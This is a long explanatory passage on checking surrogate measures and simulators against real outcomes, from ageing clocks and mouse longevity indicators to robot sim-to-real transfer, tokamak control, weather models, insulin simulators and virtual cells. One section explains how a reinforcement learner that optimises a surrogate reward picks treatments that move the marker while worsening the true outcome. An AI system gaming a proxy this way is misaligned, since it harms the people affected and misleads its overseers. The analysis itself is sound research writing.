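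CALERIE, a two-year trial of calorie restriction, let researchers try several aging clocks on the same people. It assigned 220 healthy adults without obesity, with an average age of 38, to cut their calories by 25% or eat as usual. The restricted group cut theirs by about 12% on average. Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, analysed blood from 197 participants, and other researchers applied other measures.

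| Measure | What its makers fitted it to | Result of restriction in CALERIE |
|---|---|---|
| DunedinPACE (methylation) | Decline in 817 people between the ages of 26 and 45 | Ageing 2–3% slower |
| PhenoAge (methylation) | Blood chemistry, age and deaths | No significant effect |
| GrimAge (methylation) | Blood proteins, smoking, age and deaths | No significant effect |
| Klemera-Doubal (blood chemistry) | A national health survey | 0.11 years of ageing per year, against 0.71 in controls |
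| Methylation sites linked to age | Earlier studies of methylation | A shift towards older age |

The blood-chemistry result comes from *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*, and the shift towards older age from *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans*. An earlier analysis, *Does Caloric Restriction Slow the Process of Biological Aging?* (Waziry, 2022), also found that some clocks moved in the wrong direction, though not significantly.

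Part of this disagreement may be superficial. DunedinPACE estimates how fast someone is ageing now, whereas PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate how much risk has built up over a lifetime. If ageing slows by 2.5% for two years, a person ends up about 18 days younger than they would have been, and no clock is accurate enough to detect that in a trial of this size. The blood-chemistry result is harder to reconcile with the others because it implies that ageing slowed by about 85%. A diet can improve cholesterol and blood sugar within months, so this measure may reflect better blood chemistry rather than slower ageing throughout the body.

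Waziry and colleagues note that in earlier observational studies, a 2–3% slower DunedinPACE corresponded to a mortality risk as much as 10–15% lower. Applying this figure to CALERIE assumes that people whose score falls because they eat less have the same risk of death as people whose score was low all along. Nobody has tested this version of the comparability assumption. CALERIE could not test it because follow-up ended with the diet and the trial had only 220 participants, while detecting a 15% reduction in mortality takes about 1,600 deaths.

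The DunedinPACE aging clock draws on examinations over 19 years, and PhenoAge draws on deaths over 23 years. But the people studied were living ordinary lives, so their records contain no information about drugs that none of them took.

### A lung drug and six protein clocks

In September 2026, *Nature Biotechnology* published an analysis of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. An earlier trial had given 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) reports that the new analysis used six protein clocks to estimate biological age from the blood of 42 of these patients. All six gave lower ages in treated patients, while the placebo group changed little. In patients who took 60 milligrams once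 a day, estimates from the clocks designed to measure actual age fell by 2.71 to 3.46 years in the first four weeks and then stopped falling.

Slower ageing alone cannot explain a three-year fall, because a drug that stopped ageing completely for four weeks would leave patients only four weeks younger than the controls. Either the drug reversed ageing very quickly, or the ageing clocks responded to something else.

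Improvement in the lung disease is an obvious possible explanation for the changes in the ageing clocks. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper, one reviewer pointed out that many of the proteins that differ between young and old people also differ between healthy and sick people of the same age. Successful treatment of a serious disease would therefore make a patient's blood look younger even if it had no effect on ageing. The investigators replied that changes in lung function correlated only weakly with changes in the clocks. The reviewer answered that lung function measures only part of a patient's health, and that a patient might have less inflammation throughout the body without breathing any better.

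Chance is a less convincing explanation. The investigators made 54 comparisons, across six clocks, three doses and three dates, and 21 were significant. When they shuffled the patients' group labels at random, an average of 0.15 were significant. But the six clocks share many proteins, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements, and if they all respond to lung disease, they will all be wrong for the same reason. The dose that improved lung function most, 60 milligrams once a day, affected the clocks less consistently than 30 milligrams twice a day. The drug may affect ageing separately from the disease, or the difference may be noise, since each group had only about ten patients.

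By the end of the review, the investigators had removed or toned down their claims that rentosertib slows ageing, and they presented the work as a template for using ageing clocks in trials. A better test would be to give the drug to people without lung disease. Another would be to apply the same clocks to patients taking other drugs for lung fibrosis. If those drugs also lowered biological age, treating the disease would probably explain the effect. The investigators looked for such data but found nothing suitable.

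### Twelve indicators in mice

Austad and colleagues propose to measure the rate of ageing more directly, using "ageing rate indicators". They compare an ordinary ageing clock to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone, and their indicators to a speedometer. Checking whether a car has slowed down takes two odometer readings with a wait between them, but only one speedometer reading.

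Researchers picked twelve candidate indicators of slow ageing by looking for features that slow-ageing mice have in common. They studied ten groups of these mice, of which one ate a restricted diet, five had life-extending mutations and four took life-extending drugs. The groups shared, for example, higher levels of two proteins that protect brain cells, and changes in fat tissue that reduce inflammation. An indicator has to differ between slow-ageing and normal mice, but it doesn't have to change with age.

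Most of the experiments started the diet or drug at four months of age and measured the mice at twelve months, with 10 to 20 animals of each sex per group. Austad and colleagues estimate that if the indicators can predict the results of lifespan studies, researchers could test drugs about four times faster and for about a twentieth of the cost. The indicators' ability to do this is still quite uncertain, because most of the data come from one laboratory and one stock of mice, and rapamycin, the strongest drug, does not produce one of the expected changes in white fat.

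In a related experiment, Badenoch and colleagues measured 1,051 features of small molecules in the blood of mice that had a restricted diet or one of four life-extending drugs. They trained a model on four of the five treatments and used it to predict the effect of the fifth, repeating this for each treatment. In males, the model correctly predicted longer life every time. But a model trained on males also predicted longer life for females on canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol, neither of which lengthens life in females. The surrogate misleads here because the drugs seem to produce the blood pattern of a long-lived mouse without extending life.

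The indicators need more tests on drugs that don't extend lifespan. The Interventions Testing Program has tried many of these, and since 2015 it has stored tissue from treated mice, so researchers could do part of the validation without waiting for more mice to die. However, the stored tissue comes from mice aged 22 months, and it is not yet clear whether all the indicators work at that age.

Even an unreliable indicator could be a useful filter. About 15 of every 100 drugs in the programme work at the first dose. If the indicators passed 90% of those and 20% of the rest, about 30 of the 100 would go on to lifespan studies, including 13 or 14 that work, and the success rate in those studies would rise from 15% to 44%. If the indicators passed half of the drugs that don't work, the success rate would rise only to 24%.

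### When a learner optimises the surrogate

So far, researchers have chosen treatments for reasons other than the surrogate and then measured it. In reinforcement learning, the surrogate becomes the reward, and the system searches for the treatments that raise it most. This is a much harsher test of the surrogate, because the search favours treatments that improve the measurement without improving the outcome, just as a search in a simulator favours policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

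A surrogate can be accurate for every treatment in the validation data and still fail here. Imagine a drug that lowers a blood marker by 10 points for each unit of dose, x, and changes ten-year mortality, in per cent, to

20 − 4x + x².

Suppose the mortality rate at dose x is 20 − 4x + x² percent, where −4x is the benefit and x² is a toxic effect that grows with the dose. Trials at a dose of 1 find that the marker drops by 10 points and mortality falls from 20% to 17%, so each 10-point drop seems to be worth 3 percentage points. A learner that can go up to a dose of 5 will choose 5, because the marker then falls by 50 points. The predicted mortality is 5%, but the true figure is 25%, which is higher than the 20% without treatment. The best dose is 2, with a mortality of 16%, but the marker keeps falling at higher doses and so doesn't show where to stop.

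Optimising a good surrogate can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to learn how a company should target its customers, and compared the results with actual revenue over 18 months. With one month of data, the index gave estimates of the average effect indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. The policy based on the index also did better than policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months, which did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. The company could check these results after 18 months, and its options were presumably similar to those in its earlier records. A system that invents new drugs has to wait longer to check its surrogate, and its drugs are less like those in past records.

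Software tests are surrogates too, but Liu and colleagues could find and strengthen the tests that let wrong repairs pass without waiting for a long-term outcome. The equivalent check on an ageing clock requires waiting to see how long people live.

The validation therefore has to include treatments the learner selects and follow some of them to the final outcome. It also has to be repeated as the policy changes, because each revision may lead to treatments unlike any in the earlier data. Bone density is a fairly safe reward for drugs that act on bone cells in the usual way, but a system rewarded only for density could well select fluoride. IFP argues that fluoride would not reach human trials today, because developers must first show in animals that denser bone is also stronger. This suggests that adding a second measurement, one unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first, would be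 a cheap partial safeguard.

To find blood indicators of human ageing, Austad and colleagues suggest taking samples from several hundred healthy people aged 55 or 60 and again ten years later. Researchers would then need to test several drugs, since no drug is yet known to slow ageing in people and some of those tested must work. If all the trials ran at once and took six years, like the planned metformin trial, and pooling the data and getting approval took as long as they did for bone density, the whole process would take 28 years. Better data sharing and a faster regulator could cut perhaps ten years from that. Ten trials at the metformin trial's price would cost about $500 million, no more than one osteoporosis trial, but they would be a small sample compared with the 50 trials used for bone density.

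In mice, a learner could use the indicators while checking them against lifespan. A round with eight months of treatment and a year of turnaround takes 20 months, so six rounds would fit in a decade instead of two. If the experimenters also kept some mice from every round until they died, the first lifespan results would arrive about three years after the start, during the second round. If an indicator turned out to be misleading, the learner would then lose about two rounds rather than the whole decade.

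## Simulators of machines, plasmas and weather compared with reality

A simulator, like an early measurement, has to be checked against the outcome it replaces. This takes years in a study of ageing, but engineers can test a robot's policy in minutes, and physicists can test a policy for controlling an atom in about a second. Robotics and atomic physics therefore provide much better evidence on when simulated results hold in reality.

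### Training robots in thousands of varied simulations

A robot simulator calculates how a body moves from its masses, joints and motor forces, and one graphics card can run thousands of copies in parallel. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), 4,096 simulated humanoids took a total of 153 million steps in about 50 minutes. One real robot would need 35 days at 50 steps a second, a common rate for walking robots. All of the time saved came from parallelism. Each copy ran slower than real time, taking about 37,000 steps, or roughly 12 minutes of robot time. That is fast enough when the outcome, such as a fall, comes within seconds, but a simulator of ageing would also have to run much faster than real time.

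Real motors respond late and real floors vary, so a policy that has trained in one exact simulator may fail outside it. Domain randomisation means training across many varied versions of the simulator. Before each run, the program draws new values for settings such as mass, friction, motor delay or lighting from ranges that the engineers have chosen. The learner then looks for the policy π that maximises

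average of J(π, ξ) over all settings ξ,

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ. The policy cannot read the settings, so it must either work reasonably well under all of them or infer them from how the body responds.

Training over a wide range of simulated settings tends to make policies cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 points on a dry floor and 20 on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 70 on both. If half the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 60 and training favours the careful one, which earns 30 points less than the fast gait if the real floor is always dry. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports such caution in a walking policy trained this way.

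In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid's policy trained with varied lighting and camera positions succeeded in 90% of walking tests under changed visual conditions, compared with 41% for one trained without the variation. Varying only the lighting gave 87%. These tests took place in a simulator, so they measure tolerance of visual changes and only suggest how the policy would perform on a robot.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) measured transfer on a real humanoid in three tasks that combined walking with handling objects. The model learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. With 100 simulated demonstrations per task, it succeeded 43.3% of the time, about as often as a model trained on 100 real ones (46.7%). Simulated demonstrations were much easier to produce in large numbers and in many layouts, and with 800 per task the success rate rose to 66.7%. When the experimenters changed the starting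 position, the table or the objects, a model trained on more varied simulations succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for one trained on the real demonstrations.

Randomisation helps much less when reality lies outside the chosen ranges. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), policies trained with domain randomisation let a humanoid robot walk on uneven and slippery laboratory floors, but the robot fell with every one of these policies on a soft gym mat six centimetres thick. It crossed the mat with every policy trained by a different method, which disturbs the forces at the joints during training.

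Cloth is harder still, because its stiffness can't be seen and it touches the robot in many places at once. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) describe a policy trained in randomised simulations and then tested on real cloth. It succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only 40% of the time at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging. From this and three other experiments, which are hard to compare, they conclude that heavier randomisation does the least to close the gap between simulation and reality for soft objects.

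Engineers often learn which variation a simulation is missing by watching the robot fail. *HuMBLE* (2026) found that walking styles that had worked in simulation made real robots stumble, because the ankles stayed too stiff when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team then added rough ground to the simulator and trained again. Such repairs must be done one after another, but on a robot each may take only a few days.

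### Measuring the gap with a video game

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a test platform from ordinary computers and under $400 of other parts. They trained the same algorithm for 10 million steps on each of three versions of the game Breakout. In the first, a simulation, the program gives the learner an exact picture and waits for its move. In the second, the learner sees the screen through a camera, but the game still waits. In the third, the full physical system, the game runs on a separate computer without pausing, and the learner plays through an electronic keyboard that holds each key down for 116 milliseconds.

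The scores below are averages over the middle half of 100 test games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play.

| System | Time for 10 million steps | Score of the policy trained on it | Score of the simulator-trained policy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera input | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Full physical system | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

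The simulator had the rules of the game exactly right, but the slightly dim, blurred and distorted camera picture was enough to reduce a policy far better than an average player to almost random play. The two policies trained on the real systems were just as fragile, and both fell to 0.02 when Zhou and colleagues shifted the picture by five pixels. All three policies had apparently learned to respond to one exact image, and varying the image during training might well have closed much of the gap. The experiment covers one game and one algorithm, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other tasks. The training times apply more generally because a physical system can't run faster than its hardware, although several copies in parallel could collect the same experience sooner.

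### Learning without a simulator

Results were much more encouraging for the four-legged robot built by Lupu and colleagues. All ten simulator-trained policies they tested made the real robot walk in the right direction, even though none had trained with domain randomisation. This is probably partly because the policies relied mainly on joint angles and body motion, which are easier to simulate accurately than camera images.

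The same robot also learned to walk from its own experience in about an hour, although simulation had helped to choose the settings. Lupu and colleagues first used the simulator to compare 100 combinations of settings for the simpler of their two algorithms, with ten runs of each. At 80 minutes per run, the length of the real trials, this search would have taken almost eight weeks on the robot. Learning directly on the robot is still a serious alternative to simulation when an attempt takes seconds and a broken leg takes ten minutes to repair.

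### Cooling a single atom

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling*, Peters, Wang and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same training procedure in simulation and on the real apparatus. A focused laser beam holds one caesium atom between mirrors, and the amount of light passing through the mirrors shows roughly where the atom is. The policy adjusts the strength of the beam every 27 microseconds and earns reward for reducing the atom's motion and for not losing it.

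They first trained a policy in simulation for about a million steps, then ran it on the apparatus to collect about 6,000 steps of real data. A second policy started from random behaviour and learned from these data and its own attempts. Its training differed from training in simulation only in practical details, such as updating the networks between runs instead of during them. The second policy reached 90% of its final reward after about 350 runs, whereas learning from scratch in simulation took about 2,250. The simulator-trained policy had earned about 93% of that final reward on the real apparatus.

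A run lasts less than three milliseconds, but preparing an atom brings the full cycle to a second or more. At one second each, 350 runs take about six minutes and 2,250 take under 40 minutes, so the simulator saved only about half an hour in the final training. It probably saved more time by letting the team try many training settings beforehand.

The simulator treats the atom as having only two energy levels, which works near the laser frequency used in training. At lower frequencies, other levels matter, and the predicted chance of keeping the atom diverged from the measured one. Peters and colleagues could find where the predictions failed because each measurement was quick.

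### Plasma control since 2022

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy in a simulator that then controlled the magnets of a real tokamak and held the plasma in several complicated shapes. Other teams have since repeated the approach on other machines.

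Subbotin, Sokorin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used simulation to train controllers for an American tokamak. Training one controller took less than a day on a small computer cluster. During training, they varied the starting temperatures and magnet currents and added noise to the simulated sensors. The controllers reached their targets in the first real discharge without further tuning. One controller, trained on a discharge with only short bursts of heating at 2 megawatts, kept control under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, but the plasma strayed further from the target until the heating stopped. For a second session, the team changed how the simulator treated plasma pressure, and the error in shape stayed within 1.5 centimetres. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes several more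 machine-learning controllers on the same tokamak.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned policy on the Chinese device in more than ten discharges. In seven that they describe as representative, the policy usually kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of the intended height. It improved modestly on the standard controller, which needs no simulator. The two were about equally accurate, but the policy required less effort from the magnets.

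Other recent work has not yet been tested on a real machine. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a controller that coped with biased sensors and altered physics, but only in simulation. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the company building SPARC, a tokamak intended to release more fusion energy than it takes to run. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), SPARC's builder planned to optimise the machine in a simulator before fully turning it on, which it then expected to do in late 2026 or early 2027. Until SPARC runs, the simulator can save design work, but its predictions for the machine can't be checked.

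### Weather forecasts and their daily check

Weather models make predictions without choosing actions. Conventional ones solve the equations of air flow and heat, while newer ones learn from past weather. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead at each step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which it completes in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional model, run by the European forecasting centre, on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

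Weather records are so useful partly because a forecast does not change the weather, so a model trained on decades of records has learned from the same process it must predict. That would no longer hold if someone used the model to choose where to release particles into clouds.

Weather forecasters also find out quickly when they are wrong. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast every day can check 365 forecasts a year, though these amount to fewer than 365 independent tests because the weather on neighbouring days is similar. Even with this feedback, chaos limits useful day-by-day forecasts to about two weeks.

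Rare storms test whether a learned model can forecast events unlike those in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data. The model then badly underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model forecast that region's strong storms much better, because its training data still included similar storms elsewhere. The amount of data hardly changed between these experiments, so the difference came from whether the data included similar events.

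### What success reports leave out

Published successes probably overstate how reliably policies transfer. He and Xu graded the main claim in each of 185 robot-learning papers. In 145, the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replication. Their collection consists of notable work, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

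Papers mostly don't count failures during development. In *AGILE* (2026), all five tasks worked on real humanoids, and the developers mention that earlier policies had failed because of inaccurate models of motors and contact. Readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many policies the developers tried. The developers also had no motion-tracking equipment, so they judged the real performances by eye and took their numerical results from a second simulator.

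Results also depend on which runs are counted. Peters and colleagues report that their policy cooled the atom with a time constant of 388 microseconds, averaged over runs in which the atom stayed in the trap. They give the survival rates separately, but the speed alone would make the policy look better than it is, just as a medical treatment would look better if only the survivors' recovery times were reported. They did their detailed comparison with a standard controller in the simulator.

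### Conditions for reliable substitution

| Case | Basis of the simulator | Length of a run | Wait for a check | Where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | Mechanics of rigid bodies | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | Soft ground |
| Single atom | Equations for the atom and light | Under 3 milliseconds | About a second | Laser frequencies where other energy levels matter |
| Plasma control | Magnetic and heat equations, past discharges | Up to 3 seconds of control | One discharge | Stronger heating than in training |
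| Weather | Equations of air flow, decades of records | Ten days | Ten days | Storms stronger than any in the records |

In every case, the builders knew the equations that govern the system or had extensive records of it, and most had some of both. Without either, a simulator can produce predictions that look plausible but are badly wrong. In one test from *Beyond Domain Randomization*, a learned model predicted steady walking for a policy that failed completely in the reference simulator.

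How long an error can go uncorrected matters more here than the number of steps. Subbotin and colleagues' controller made a decision every 250 microseconds, or 12,000 in three seconds. In the worst case of the simulation lemma, even a small error per step would ruin a run that long, but this controller measured the plasma again before each decision and corrected its course. This feedback requires sensors that reveal errors in time to act on them. A doctor who reviews a patient every week can make similar corrections only if the harm shows up in the tests.

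**Cheap and frequent checks** against reality make an inaccurate simulator usable, because its builders can find and repair its errors. The stumbling robots and the second plasma session are examples. A ten-year programme could run thousands of such checks on a robot, but it could not run even one on a forecast of what a new drug does after 20 years.

**Operation inside the validated range.** The Breakout policy had perfect rules, short games and quick checks, but it still failed because it had not been trained on camera pictures. The other three conditions therefore do not guarantee transfer, but they make it possible to find the edge of the validated range and extend it. A plasma team can raise the heating in small steps and compare each discharge with the simulator before going further. A trial of a long-term treatment can also proceed in steps, from one year to two and then to five, but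 each step takes as long as the period it tests.

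## Simulators of cells, bodies and clinical trials compared with reality

Researchers can check some simulators of the human body almost as quickly as they can check models of plasma or weather. The best-established one predicts blood sugar, which reacts to a meal or an injection within hours.

### Testing insulin pumps on 300 virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. High blood sugar harms the eyes and kidneys over many years, while too much insulin can make a patient collapse the same day. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm picks an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built the UVA/Padova simulator to test such algorithms before any patient relies on them.

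The simulator tracks glucose from the gut into the blood and tissues, together with insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, it consists of 13 differential equations, and each virtual patient has its own values for 36 physiological parameters. Its builders drew these values from distributions that describe real patients, creating 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also added the typical errors of sensors and pumps. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the program simulates a day of automatic insulin control in under two seconds, more than 43,000 times faster than real time.

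In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of control algorithms. That acceptance now extends to certain tests of new insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. The simulator did not replace trials in people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that an algorithm can do well in the simulator and badly in patients, so the simulator is mainly useful for ruling out poor algorithms and trying extreme situations. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review by Balmus, Wang and colleagues, reports that six control algorithms have since reached clinical practice.

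The version the FDA accepted had serious faults. It underestimated how often blood sugar falls too low, the main danger of automatic dosing, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013, the builders corrected insulin's effect at low glucose levels and added glucagon. But a virtual patient, unlike a real one, still reacted identically to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added daily rhythms, and *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that its day-long glucose curves closely matched real sensor readings. These improvements took nine years, even though each comparison with a patient needs only a day or so of data. The simulator also leaves out exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

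Balmus and colleagues describe a study that used the simulator to test faster-acting insulins. The simulated insulin levels matched laboratory experiments, but this was not an independent test because the model's inputs came from the same experiments.

Blood sugar control is close to an ideal medical case for reinforcement learning. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a learned insulin controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, without risk to real patients. At two seconds of computing per simulated day, ten years of treatment would take about two hours. The simulation would produce blood sugar readings, but not the eye and kidney damage that makes those readings matter.

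### Drugs that disturb the heartbeat

Some drugs cause torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, by blocking the channels through which charged particles enter and leave heart cells. Laboratory tests can measure how strongly a drug blocks each type of channel. In the simplest models,

share of channels still working = 1 / (1 + C / IC<sub>50</sub>),

where C is the drug's concentration and IC<sub>50</sub> is the concentration that blocks half the channels. At a tenth of the IC<sub>50</sub>, about 91% still work. The simulator reduces each current accordingly and calculates whether the cell recovers normally after a beat. This has to cover several channels at once, because blocking one can offset the effect of blocking another.

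In a 2017 study that Balmus and colleagues review, Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 compounds on 1,213 versions of a human heart cell, whose currents varied in strength as they do in people's cells. The simulated abnormalities predicted the known clinical risk with 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for experiments on isolated rabbit hearts, so a model of human cells can apparently predict risk to people better than a real heart from another species. With only 62 compounds, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%, but even the low end is no worse than the 75% from rabbit hearts.

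The check was quick because the compounds already had a clinical record. The simulation covers only a drug's immediate effect on the heartbeat. The drugs tested in CAST killed people whose hearts were already damaged, so a model of healthy heart cells might not have revealed the danger.

A liver simulator called DILIsym extends this kind of safety test to weeks of treatment. The migraine drug telcagepant had worked, but liver damage ended its development. In 285 virtual patients, the simulator reproduced that damage and indicated a lower risk for four newer drugs of the same class. Trials in people also showed a lower risk for all four. But Balmus and colleagues note that these trial data existed by the time the simulation study came out, so the simulation was not a blind forecast.

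### Body weight, but not disease

Diet also has a good simulator, but only for its effect on body weight. Kevin Hall, then a physiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, and his colleagues published the model in *The Lancet* in 2011. In the model, a lighter body burns less energy, so the gap between energy eaten and energy burned closes as weight falls. Someone who eats 240 kilocalories a day less eventually loses about 10 kilograms, half of it in the first year and 95% within about three years. An old rule of thumb, which equates a kilogram of body weight with about 7,700 kilocalories, ignores this slowdown and predicts that the same person would lose 11 kilograms every year indefinitely.

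Researchers later ran the model in reverse on participants in the calorie-restriction trial CALERIE, using their weights to estimate how much they ate. On average, the results were within about 40 kilocalories a day of laboratory estimates. This is a solid two-year check of how the model relates food intake to body weight, which is easy to measure.

The model cannot show whether a diet prevents heart attacks. It would barely have distinguished the groups in PREDIMED, which differed mainly in the kinds of food they ate rather than in energy intake. Predicting heart attacks would require a second model linking weight and food to disease, and the data for that link come from the long trials that a simulator was supposed to replace.

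### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the most famous case of a computer model replacing slow laboratory work in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence without simulating the folding. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971.

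AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure were tested unusually well. In a competition held every two years, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next best entrant's. In July 2021, DeepMind released predictions for nearly every human protein, though the high-confidence predictions covered only a little over half of the proteins' total length.

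Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues that this worked because the archive already existed, the desired output was well defined, and scientists could check it. Cancer has no such archive, and researchers cannot build one by organising existing records, because much of what they need to know has never been measured in a living body.

Most proteins fold within seconds or less, but purifying them and working out their shapes took years. That delay was turnaround rather than outcome latency. AlphaFold therefore shows that a learned model can remove a great deal of laboratory work, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can remove the wait for something that has not happened yet.

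### Virtual cells against simple averages

The next goal is a virtual cell, a model that predicts how a cell reacts when a researcher switches off a gene or adds a drug. These models usually predict the activity of thousands of genes. Several laboratories have trained large neural networks to do this, often on data from millions of cells. The obvious test is whether the networks predict better than very simple methods.

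Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such networks with deliberately crude rivals. In one test, the data came from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival method just added up the two single effects:

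prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells.

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict cases where two genes together do something unexpected. The data contained 5,035 such cases, but no network was better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change.

For genes not perturbed in the training data, no network consistently did better than simply predicting the average response to all the other perturbations. A linear model first trained on perturbations in a separate dataset did best throughout. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits the argument about untried actions, since records of undisturbed cells contain little information about how cells respond to intervention.

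Larger tests have since given more detailed results, but not much more encouraging ones. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Predicted and real gene activity usually had a correlation above 0.95, but this is a weak test because most genes hardly react to most perturbations. If 100 of 10,000 genes change, a model that predicts no change is right about 99% of them and useless for drug discovery. The best model at identifying the genes that changed most, PerturbNet, found 56% of them on average when a single gene was perturbed, while most others often failed. No method transferred reliably from one type of cell to another.

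*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, three of them simple baselines, and found the same pattern. In immune cells from new donors, every model's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, yet the models identified only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes. For pairs of genes that had each appeared in training, no model reached 20%. With new drugs, two models got the direction of change right for about 81% of affected genes but predicted changes less than 30% of the true size. A researcher could use such a model to guess whether a drug will raise or lower a gene's activity, but not to choose a dose.

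The newest results are mixed. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a model that beat its rivals on nearly every measure in two large datasets and came second in a smaller one. *OCCAM* (November 2026) describes a model that led in 5 of 12 comparisons once simple baselines were included. It was better than all of those baselines at telling perturbations apart. On a line of embryonic stem cells, however, it and four other networks had errors at least ten times as large as those from predicting the average of untreated cells. *The Delta Gap*, from the same month, reports that a simple linear method beat every deep model tested, three of which reached correlations of only 0.08 to 0.21 with the real changes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that the evidence is still inconclusive, partly because the ranking depends so much on the measure.

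An open competition, the Virtual Cell Challenge, had similar results. More than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025, and the organisers acknowledged in Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that the models did not yet consistently beat simple methods. One entrant, Turbine, finished 15th with a regression technique from 1970, which it describes in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task, which is to predict responses in six cell lines without any training data on how those lines respond to perturbation.

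More experiments should improve these models, and cell experiments are quick. Li and colleagues collected cells for their dataset after three or four days of treatment. But the measurement destroys the cell, so nobody can follow one cell through a treatment, and most datasets contain a single time point. For this reason, McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* that computation alone cannot produce a virtual cell and that faster experiments and better measurements have to come first. In the short term, according to Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026), developers mostly want a filter that discards weak drug ideas before the expensive tests, not a replacement for animal studies or clinical trials.

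### Virtual patients and predicted control groups

A virtual trial gives a simulated treatment to a group of simulated patients. SIRIUS, the one that looks furthest ahead, simulates inclisiran, a cholesterol drug that patients take twice a year. It links equations for cholesterol and for the growth and rupture of fatty deposits in the arteries to a statistical model of death from heart disease. In 204,691 virtual patients, inclisiran lowered LDL cholesterol by 49.7% and reduced major events such as heart attacks and strokes by 25.2% over five years. These figures are forecasts, made while real five-year trials were still running.

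SIRIUS also passed a test against five years of outcomes in patients on evolocumab, which lowers the same kind of cholesterol by a different route. The forecast for inclisiran assumes that lowering this cholesterol prevents heart attacks to about the same extent whichever drug is used. That is plausible because many completed trials support the link, but a 12-week record of a completely new drug could not establish it.

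Strictly speaking, a digital twin is a model of one patient that doctors keep updating with new measurements and use to choose treatment. Balmus and colleagues know of no virtual trial that has used one. A randomised trial of 72 people with diabetes used personalised simulations, which are close to digital twins, to retune insulin settings every two weeks. Participants with access to the simulations could try out changes before making them, and their blood sugar stayed in the target range for longer.

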